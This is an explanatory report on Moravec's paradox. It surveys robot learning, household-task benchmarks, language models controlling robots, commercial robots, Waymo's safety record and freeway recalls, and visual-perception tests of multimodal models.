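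An ordinary computer can work out the moves to solve a Rubik's cube in almost no time, but learning to make them with one hand took roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. The team completed this in several months by running 920 machines at once. The experiment shows that a manual skill can be much harder for machines than the reasoning that goes with it. This fits Moravec's comparison well, except that turning a cube with one hand is also hard for adults, and no one-year-old can do it.

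### Training under varied physics

The policy learned by reinforcement learning, in which training makes actions that earn higher scores more likely. About twelve times a second, the policy received estimates of where the fingertips and cube were, along with the next goal, and chose a small adjustment for each of the hand's 20 powered joints. It earned points for bringing the cube closer to the goal and 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

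A policy that practices in a single simulation also learns that simulation's errors. To avoid this, the researchers used domain randomization, varying the simulated physics from one attempt to the next. Training began with values measured from the real hand. The program tested the policy at the edges of the allowed ranges. If the policy did well with the lightest cube allowed so far, for example, the program allowed lighter ones, and if it did badly, the program narrowed the range. By the end, the cube could weigh from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity could be from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, although the real figure is about 9.8.

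The policy had a memory, which let it adjust to whichever version of the physics it was in. In 10,000 simulated trials, it took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and about 4 seconds per flip once it had adjusted. The team then copied the policy to the real hand without further training.

The researchers measured the benefit of the automatic method on an easier task, turning a plain block to one position after another, up to 50 in a row. They trained one policy with ranges chosen by hand and another for the same time with the automatic method. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, averaging 42.5 positions against 40.5, but much worse on the real hand, averaging 2.7 against 13.3.

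The camera system showed the same problem even more clearly. The researchers trained one version on simulated pictures without varying the lighting, colors or camera angles. Its error in judging the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real pictures. When they trained it on varied pictures, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real pictures.

### Legged robots

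The same method has worked much better for walking. In 2020, researchers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk in a simulator that contained only rigid ground, including hills and steps. They first trained a "teacher" policy with exact information about the simulated terrain, including its shape and friction. They then trained a "student" policy to make the same movements using only recent readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors, since a real robot can't measure the friction of the ground ahead. The student had to infer what it was walking on from how its legs had just responded.

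The real robot then walked over mud, snow, loose rubble and streams, none of which it had encountered in training. Two years later, a version that could also sense the ground ahead completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

Training also now needs much less computation. *机器人顶会CoRL放榜，广工校友夺魁* (钟 and 周, 2026) reports that the best-paper award at the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning went to SuperMimic, a method from Berkeley for controlling a humanoid's whole body. It trained for three hours on one graphics processor and outperformed an earlier method that had used 128 for a week, about 7,000 times as much processor time. SuperMimic uses a differentiable model of the robot's physics, which lets the training program calculate how changing a movement would change the result instead of relying on trial and error. The team also tested the trained policy on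 a real humanoid, a Unitree G1.

### How vision-language-action models learn

Reinforcement learning in a simulator needs a good simulation of the task, and as the previous section explained, nobody has one for cloth, food or dishwater. For household work, most researchers instead train robots to copy people. The usual tool is a vision-language-action model, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as a single network that replaces separate programs for seeing, planning and acting.

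Developers usually begin with a network that has learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can recognize a sponge and understand "wipe the counter". They then train it on recordings of people steering robots through many tasks. Each moment in a recording includes the camera images, the robot's joint positions, the instruction and the movement the person made next. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to that movement. Finally, the developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a few hours of recordings of the particular task they want it to do.

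While the robot works, the model receives the latest images, the joint positions and the instruction, and outputs a short series of movements, typically covering about the next second. The robot carries out some or all of them, and the model starts again with new images.

Copying alone leaves a robot unprepared for its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a better method, which trains the robot on demonstrations, then on corrections that a person makes when the robot goes wrong, and finally on its own attempts. The paper compares this to the way a person learns to assemble boxes, first by being shown the basics, then by being corrected, and then by practicing alone. The OpenAI hand learned through practice from the start. When it turned the wrong face, its best policies could usually turn the face back and carry on, although no one had demonstrated this.

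### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025, the roboticist Holson set his colleagues five events in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. He had noticed that robots learned well by copying people when an activity, such as folding a towel, lasted 10 to 30 seconds and people could record it hundreds of times. He therefore chose tasks with other demands, such as force at the wrist or careful use of the fingertips. A general-purpose robot had to do the task on its own, within ten times Holson's own time, and the video had to be uncut and at normal speed.

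Three months later, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops vision-language-action models, reported its attempts. The table is based on its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

| Event | Gold task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Done |
| Laundry | Hang a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out | Gripper too wide for the sleeve; turned a sock inside out instead (silver) |
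| Tools | Unlock a door with a key | Done, but the robot picked the key up from a table |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange by hand | Done only with a metal tool; used a dog-waste bag instead (silver) |
| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan | Done |

The company also tried several of the easier tasks, including making a peanut butter sandwich and folding an inside-out T-shirt. On average, its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings, and the sock needed about eight. The company described the work as a side project and said it hadn't done everything it could to make the robots reliable.

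For comparison, the company fine-tuned on the same tasks an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier robot training. This model never succeeded and on average got only 9% of the way through. So a few hours of training were enough for the other model only because it had already been trained broadly on moving robots.

Physical Intelligence concludes from this that Moravec's paradox is about missing data. Its experiment supports part of that view, because adding robot data raised the success rate from zero to about half. But the robot couldn't do two of the tasks, the shirt and the orange, within the rules because its gripper was too wide, a problem that more data would not have solved.

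Robots completed nearly all the challenges within three months, about fifteen months sooner than Holson had expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he had thought household robots were fifteen years away. Holson is an experienced roboticist and chose the tasks himself, but his ranking of their difficulty for robots held up only moderately well. Physical Intelligence thought the sandwich, a silver task, was harder than the key, a gold one. Its robot went through the gold-medal door, which has to be pulled, while the silver medal for a push door was still unclaimed, perhaps because nobody had bothered to enter.

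Holson's contest shows that a robot can do a task, but not how reliably it can do it. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good video in five attempts, and a patient company could get a good video from a robot that succeeds only once in fifty. A video may not even show that the task was done properly. In his follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson mentions that several readers thought the robots were waving a sponge around without cleaning much. He added a task in which no trace of a ketchup spill may remain on the counter. He also dropped the rule against speeding up videos because he couldn't get robot companies to follow it.

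The follow-up has fifteen harder tasks, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, sorting a hand of cards and putting a cover on a duvet. Several require speed, which none of the original tasks did. Holson describes robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". He also kept open a stricter version of the key task, in which the key lands in the robot's hand and the robot has to line it up without using its other hand.

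GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place* (2026) relays a claim by the Chinese company Xingdong Era that in April 2026 its robot peeled an orange by hand, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool. A company's announcement is weak evidence of how often its robot can do this, but a humanlike hand could plausibly overcome an obstacle caused by the gripper.

### Short tasks and long tasks in simulation

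Benchmarks can provide the success rates that videos leave out. On 18 short simulated tasks from the RLBench benchmark, such as stacking objects, the best method succeeded in 89.4% of attempts as of January 2026, up from about 48% in 2022. Each task came with 100 demonstrations. BEHAVIOR-1K contains a thousand simulated household activities, which its designers chose by asking people what they wanted robots to do. In a 2025 contest on fifty of these activities, the best team completed 12.4% of its attempts.

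Stanford HAI gives both figures, and its summary describes the second as success in "real household tasks", but the chapter makes clear that the homes were simulated. No physical robot took part, and the chores are real in the sense that people want help with them. Someone who reads only the summary could wrongly conclude that robots failed in people's homes.

The contest used house-scale scenes from Stanford (2025), where a two-armed robot has to find objects, carry them between rooms and leave everything in the required state. Each activity had ten hidden test layouts, making 500 attempts in total, and the winning team completed about 62 of them. It scored about 26% when partly finished activities counted. Stanford's rules allowed each attempt twice the average time people had needed to do the activity by remote control. These remote-controlled demonstrations total about 1,200 hours, averaging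 seven minutes each.

Household activities take more steps than short tasks, and that alone could explain most of the gap between 89.4% and 12.4%, even if they require no extra ability such as planning. A robot that gets each step right 96% of the time will complete a three-step task 88% of the time and a fifty-step task only 13% of the time. OpenAI's hand finished 43 actions in a fifth of its trials, which also works out to about 96% per action. The counts of three and fifty steps are only illustrative, but they show that the same skill at each step could produce both benchmark scores.

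The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, describes two problems besides length in *winning behavior 1k challenge*. First, many situations look alike to a robot without a memory. A closed cupboard, for example, looks the same before and after the robot has put the plates away. Second, all 200 demonstrations of each activity were successful, so the policy had nothing to copy after a mistake. A robot's score at housework therefore depends on remembering what it has done and noticing when it has dropped something, as well as on how it moves.

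The contest's 2026 edition is harder. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) set 100 activities and supplied 20,000 demonstrations, so its scores can't be compared directly with the 12.4%. Under the rules in Stanford's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Updates* (2026), a policy has an average of one second of computing time for each tiny step of the simulation, or nearly eleven hours for the longest activity, and the simulation pauses while it computes. A high score would therefore show that a policy can choose good movements, but not that it can choose them fast enough for a real kitchen.

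### General models controlling robots

Language models that can plan a dinner but have never trained on a robot let researchers study planning and movement separately. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, connected twelve such models to several robots, mostly in simulation. The study varied how much of the work the model had to do itself. In some tests, the model controlled the robot's movements directly or wrote a program to do so. In others, it gave directions to a policy that could already move the robot.

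In the manipulation tests, the models controlled a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then replied with seven numbers that moved the hand, turned it, or opened and closed the gripper. Each model made 200 attempts, five at each of 40 tasks. The best one, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 attempts (5.5%), and several never succeeded. Newer models were much better at reaching and grasping the right object, but usually failed before completing the task.

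The researchers then gave the language models access to MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement. The language models could accept, edit or replace each proposal. Success rose substantially for every language model, including the older ones, but all of them did worse than MolmoAct alone because they interfered with good proposals. Mythos Preview did worse in this setup than two of its predecessors because it relied on its own judgment too often.

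The language models became useful on tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do alone. On three new tasks in the same kitchens, MolmoAct failed every attempt by itself but sometimes succeeded when a strong language model supervised it. With Mythos Preview supervising, a significant portion of the attempts succeeded, though each model had only 36 attempts. Several of the newer models followed MolmoAct's proposals much less often than the older ones did. They were better at detecting when it was failing, but they often couldn't correct the failure themselves.

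Much of what looked like clumsiness in the general models was poor judgment of where things were. In the direct tests, the models only chose where the hand should go next, so they didn't have to work out how to bend the arm's joints or time its motors. The researchers also let the models place a red X on the picture from the gripper's camera and ask what object was there and how far away it was. With this aid, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%, with no change to the arm or its controls.

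Walking tests gave a similar result. The researchers connected the models to a four-legged robot with a trained walking policy, so a model only had to choose a speed and direction. Across eleven navigation tasks, including mazes and searches, the best score was 54 out of 100. All the models did better when told which way the robot was facing. In one task, the models saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to give all their commands in advance. Most failed at first and improved after a few practice runs. On a longer course, neither of the two models the researchers singled out, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, finished even after twenty practice runs. The models therefore also had difficulty with route planning, which seems to belong to the reasoning half of Moravec's comparison.

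The same failures appeared on a real four-legged robot, though the researchers made too few runs to give success rates. No model completed a lap of an office hallway. When Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table, the robot charged at the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it.

A more recent demonstration supports the idea that keeping track of places is a large part of the problem. In *HomeBody* (September 2026), Huh, Gu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT Astra ready-made skills for a real humanoid, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, along with a stored record of what the robot had seen and where. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered up coffee bags, threw away old cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. As demonstrations, these have the same limits as Holson's videos, but the system succeeded at work that requires the kind of memory the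 earlier models lacked.

Berman and colleagues' models are no longer the newest, and their scores will soon be out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced a test in which current models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and is then tested on ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote.

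### Walking compared with handling objects

Robots did not learn to walk and to handle objects at about the same time, which suggests that some physical skills are harder for machines than others. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) contrasts this with laundry, which Fung considers the real test.

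Sprinting is a narrow skill, and powerful motors help. A runner on an empty track doesn't have to find, pick up or place anything. Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, considers the non-sporting events at the Games the true test. He thinks the hardest part of handling objects is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. The Alpine hike is therefore better evidence than the sprint, because the robot had to recover from slips on ground it had never seen. But losing its footing was the only kind of mistake it had to recover from, while a robot making a sandwich can drop the knife, tear the bread or knock over the jar.

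But in Berman and colleagues' study, hands were easier than legs. General models controlling robots without a trained policy completed a few kitchen tasks with the arm, but none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, even though the researchers paused the simulator to let the models think. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could give fewer than one. Four legs were easier than two, and several models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted.

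The reversal occurs because different weaknesses cause failures in manipulation and in walking. An arm bolted to a table stays in place while its controller computes the next move, and it can often retry a failed grasp, whereas a humanoid falls over if its controller responds too slowly. Practice in simulation gives a walking policy the fast reactions it needs, but it helps much less with a hand that has to touch many different things.

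Children learn crude versions of walking and handling objects in the opposite order from trained robots. A baby can grab a rattle at about five months, long before walking, but needs several more years to learn to spread peanut butter. Factory robots were also picking up simple objects decades before any robot could hike. So walking and handling objects are too broad to rank by difficulty, for children or robots, without specifying the ground and the object.

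## Robots and driverless cars in everyday use

Companies can choose where their robots work and which objects the robots handle, and most autonomous robots now in commercial use work in places that suit them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covers how well such robots performed as of February 2026. Driverless taxis have a longer public record, and their successes and failures don't divide neatly between thinking and perceiving.

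### Fourteen tasks in five grades

Rivière and Denain picked five industrial, six household and three navigation tasks. They wanted tasks that matter economically, that use skills needed elsewhere, and that robots had attempted often enough to judge. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its reliability, its speed compared with a person's, its cost, and how well the skill transferred to new objects and places. They gave each task one of five grades.

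| Grade | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | |
| Validated in the lab | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Fold laundry; tidy a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
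| Production deployment | Pick items of varying weight and fragility | | Maneuver underwater |

Robots are much better at navigating than at handling objects. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. They conclude that autonomy works where the surroundings are "controlled or forgiving". A warehouse is controlled because its owner can arrange it around the robot, and open water is forgiving because small errors of position rarely matter there.

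The grades depend partly on how Rivière and Denain wrote the tasks. The cooking task includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which they admit is a harder standard than the one for furniture, while the underwater task involves no handling of objects. No one has published reliability figures for the underwater vehicles, so Rivière and Denain infer a success rate well above 99% because customers have kept using them for years.

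The table supports the inverse claim less than it first seems to. Inspecting a pipe at a depth of 50 meters takes a trained diver, while a child can water a plant, but the dive is hard for people mainly because they can't breathe water, not because steering past a pipe takes rare skill. And picking up a bag of candy without crushing it is easy for people, yet robots now do it commercially.

### Scripted arms and remote control

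Rivière and Denain count a robot as autonomous only if it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts without human control. That excludes most industrial robots in use. One of their examples is a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on one car frame after another. Such arms can return to a stored position to within a tenth of a millimeter, thousands of times in a row, which no human welder can do. The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in 1961, long before Moravec wrote.

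The welding arm doesn't refute Moravec's original claim, which was about perception and mobility, because the arm perceives nothing and stays in one place. Engineers store its path in advance, and clamps hold every frame in the same position. If a frame arrived five centimeters to the left, an arm without sensors would miss the joint. The arm does show that the difficulty lay in fitting movement to a changing scene, not in making it precise, fast or tireless.

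Rivière and Denain leave out remotely operated robots because a person sees and decides for them. This matters most for home robots, whose makers don't always say whether a person is controlling them. The company 1X sells a humanoid called Neo for $20,000, or $500 a month, and has shown it watering plants, but Rivière and Denain think the demonstration was probably not autonomous.

For decades, homes have had machines that follow a fixed script. A dishwasher sprays water at every surface inside it, so it can clean plates without detecting where they are. Its designers changed the task so that it no longer needed a person's skill at washing up. Someone still has to find the plates, scrape them and fit them into the rack, and robots do that mostly in demonstrations. How hard dishwashing is for machines therefore depends on whether the task includes this preparation.

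### Warehouses, laundries and homes

Rivière and Denain place only one handling task, warehouse picking, in the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm fixed in one spot, takes items out of storage pods and puts others in, at close to human speed. It handles books, bottles and soft packets, works in an area without people, and signals for help when it can't manage an item. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots like these succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

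Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But they put most robots at three to ten times slower than a person, and 20 hours is only two and a half ordinary shifts, so most robots would still do less in a day than one worker. Figure's humanoid, for example, sorted packages for an hour at about a quarter of a worker's speed. At that rate, it would do a little over 60% of one person's shift in 20 hours. Speed matters much less in a home, where a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

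How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on the items. Dyna Robotics reported that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60% of human speed. The robot therefore took about 100 seconds per napkin and a person would take about a minute, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate. The company's commercial record is better evidence. Over three months, its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients, and 99% of them passed inspection.

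Those towels were nearly uniform. A household robot would need to fold jeans, sweaters and duvets, including newly bought ones, without being retrained each time. Physical Intelligence's robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, the best sign so far that the skill can transfer. However, Rivière and Denain found no company that had commercially deployed a robot to fold the full range of ordinary clothes.

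### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells more than half a million rides a week in driverless cars. Rivière and Denain mention driverless taxis as the best-known success in navigation but don't grade them.

In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June. Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,025 for human drivers.

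Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash counts come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which other researchers can check. It takes the human rates from police records in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. According to Waymo, through March 2026 its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.91. The human figure includes an upward correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.7, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

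The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion about earlier driving. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68% reduction in crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81%. The results varied by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than people's in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also relied on crash reports filed with NHTSA, so its study is an independent check on the analysis but less of one on the data.

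Waymo's cars improve on human drivers most in the crashes they can control. Over the distance they had driven by March, people would have had about 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 13. They had only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, probably because they have less control over being hit from behind. According to IIHS, they ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people did, but other drivers ran into the back of them only 40% less often.

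IIHS's president, David Harkey, points out that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", and Waymo's comparison includes those drivers. A machine never gets tired or looks at a phone, so it could beat the human average even if it understood traffic somewhat less well than a sober, alert driver. The record is strong evidence that driverless cars are safer than the drivers now on those streets, but weaker evidence that they see or judge a scene better than a person who is paying attention.

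The human rates also leave out freeways, so the 82% can't show how Waymo compares with people there.

### Closed lanes and hidden officers

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

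Waymo took its cars off freeways while it rewrote the software. The new version was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car down if it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help.

The changes weren't enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, describes how the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".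 Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company says none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. The recall over closed freeway lanes still had no software fix on November 30, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on November 6.

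An earlier recall concerned Waymo cars that stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but sometimes drove on before the lights went off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. NHTSA is now investigating whether the recall's fix failed, because most of the known violations came after it.

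These failures have more to do with understanding the situation than with detecting objects or steering. A car that passes between two cones without touching them has probably detected both, but it has not recognized that a row of cones closes off everything behind it. The cars that stopped for school buses had recognized the situation but left too soon. A person knows that an officer's order still holds when a passing truck hides the officer from view.

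These look like failures of common sense. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, believers in the paradox count seeing, moving and common sense among the things that are easy for people and hard for machines. Driverless cars do not do all three equally well. Waymo's software sees and steers well enough to cross a busy city, but it can still misunderstand a scene that an ordinary driver understands at a glance. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains fits this difference better than the paradox does, because nobody can list in advance every way a road crew or a police officer might rearrange the traffic.

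Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, which makes them simpler than city streets, but stopping safely is harder on them. On a 25-mile-an-hour street, a driverless car can usually stop if its software can't determine what to do. At 65 miles an hour, it travels 29 meters every second and needs almost seven times the braking distance, and stopping in a moving lane is itself dangerous. Waymo acknowledges a related problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

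### How a safe average can include bad failures

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with the freeway ban, because almost all the miles in the average are ordinary ones. Suppose people have 3.9 injury crashes per million miles on every kind of road, and a driverless car has 0.7 on ordinary miles. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 contains something strange, such as a closed lane, and that the car's injury crash rate on those miles is 100 times a person's. Those miles would add only 0.04 crashes per million miles to the car's average. The car would have 81% fewer injury crashes than people, instead of 82% fewer.

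Nobody was hit in the closed-lane incidents, so they didn't affect the crash rate. They were also rare. At their spring pace, Waymo's cars would have driven about 22 million miles in the 40 days when the eleven incidents happened, which is one incident for every two million miles. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, because most of the driving was on other roads. People drive into work zones too, often enough that highway crews park trucks fitted with crash cushions behind them. Without a human rate for the same mistake, it is hard to tell whether Waymo's cars made it more often than people do or were only more conspicuous.

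A regulator still has good reason to treat drunk drivers and Waymo's cars differently. A regulator can infer little about other drivers from one drunk driver, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a scene that causes an error in one is likely to cause the same error in the others. That is how seven of them could enter closed lanes on a single day. The advantage of shared software is that a successful correction reaches the whole fleet within days.

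### Who chooses the setting

Everyday use produces more evidence than any laboratory can, including failures that a company would leave out of a video. But the operator decides where the machine works. Before the ban, Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cities in its safety analysis get no significant snow. NHTSA describes Waymo's first remedy for flooded roads as tighter weather limits and updated maps, which kept the cars away from deep water before the company had a lasting fix for how they responded to it.

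Driverless cars and robots also still get help from people. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's service is "highly automated" but not autonomous, because remote staff can step in when a car has trouble. Vulcan also requests human help, and Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots work in offices and on campuses, has said that many unusual cases needed remote control. Rivière and Denain's distinction between autonomous and remotely operated machines is therefore a matter of degree, and a crash rate doesn't show how often someone stepped in. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may reflect a system that no longer exists.

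Cost and law can also keep people from using a machine that already works. Rivière and Denain think a robot that reliably folded laundry and cleaned could find a large market at around $20,000, but Figure's humanoid costs $130,000. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. He argues that such delays give society time to prepare. Because of these delays, the date when a machine becomes common is also a poor measure of when it became capable.

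Wide use can be just as misleading, since it can make robots seem more capable than they are. Cleaning robots and robot lawn mowers make up a $10 billion market, although their skills are very limited. Such robots can be useful anyway because their mistakes often matter little. If a robot vacuum misses a patch of carpet, it does no harm and can clean the patch the next day.

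## Visual tests that people find easy

When a robot fails at a household chore, the cause may be a bad gripper, a slow controller or a misreading of the scene. Berman and colleagues found signs of misreading when adding a red mark to the camera picture raised one model's success rate fivefold. Questions about pictures test scene reading directly, because the model, usually a multimodal language model that accepts both images and text, only has to process an image and give a written answer. Neural networks have labeled photographs well since 2012, but naming objects is a small part of seeing. Newer tests involve counting objects, judging how far apart they are, or following a tangled rope to its end.

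### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The Google team wrote seed questions and added three close variants of each. At least one of five models had to get a seed question wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or eyesight, and so simple that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

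The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 86% on a measure of consistency, which gives credit for a family of questions only if a model answers all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

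If a model tries each of a family's four variants four times, it must answer correctly all sixteen times to pass the family. A model that made errors at random 3% of the time would pass only 61% of the families (0.97^16). The models actually passed 86%, so their errors must cluster in the other 14%, where they are wrong about one time in five. The same five models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they could answer the questions in those families, but not reliably.

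Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that this includes 31% that misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% that miscounted objects. The 73% is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but those questions must still have produced errors at about twice the rate of the text questions, or more. Extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

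### Following a rope and counting eggs

Models do far worse when they have to examine many parts of a picture in turn. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test made up of 17 such tasks. One task is to follow a tangled rope from end to end and list the labeled points along it. Another is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. A program drew the underlying shapes at random, so the researchers knew the exact answers, and an image generator then turned each drawing into a realistic picture.

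Three people each answered all 85 questions at their own pace. They scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%, an average of 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine questions right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right. Longer reasoning barely improved the models' scores.

Small errors could add up to a score this low, because one mistake in the list of points makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a rope has ten crossings. A model that picks the right strand at each crossing 80% of the time will trace the whole rope correctly 11% of the time. To trace it correctly 96% of the time, a person needs to pick the right strand 99.6% of the time. So even if this explains the score, the model is fifty times as likely as the person to go wrong at each crossing.

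Zhang and colleagues think people do better because they keep looking back at the picture as they work, using each finding to decide where to look next. A model converts the picture once into a fixed set of numbers and then reasons from them. It can still shift its attention among those numbers, so its design doesn't rule out careful looking, but the scores suggest that it rarely looks carefully. Models that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, and they often failed to notice when a program had misread the picture.

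The people in this test were about as accurate as the best models were on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam. Someone who was right 96.1% of the time and made mistakes at random would get sixteen answers in a row right only 53% of the time. People might therefore look unreliable too if researchers scored them for consistency. A fair comparison would have people answer the same families of questions as often as the models do.

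Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 since Zhang and colleagues ran their test in mid-2026, so those scores may understate what models can do now. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the more recent GPT-6 Astra, on 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. A question could enter the test only if three people, each working alone, answered it correctly. The team then removed the questions that were easy for models.

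GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 65.6%, though a question counted as correct if any one of three attempts was right. It scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart but only 27.5% on counting, and no other model scored higher on counting. Qwen-3.8-Max scored 63.9% overall and 22.9% on counting. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 10.7% on counting. Models have therefore improved at counting, but they remain much worse at it than at other visual skills.

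Counting eggs, like following a rope, can require people to work in steps. They can take in three or four objects at a glance, but they count larger groups a few at a time and have to remember which ones they have already counted. The task is easy for them if difficulty is measured by error rate, but less easy if it is measured by time.

Two more tests from late 2026 sorted models' failures by cause. *TuringSpace* (2026) had models click and drag things on a screen to solve puzzles like the ones websites use to keep out bots. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of the failures, and misjudging depth was the leading cause for every model. Reasoning errors caused 35.5%, and trouble with the screen itself caused 7.4%. Even in puzzles that required the model to work out the result of rotating, folding or cutting an object, misreading the picture caused 35 of 63 failures.

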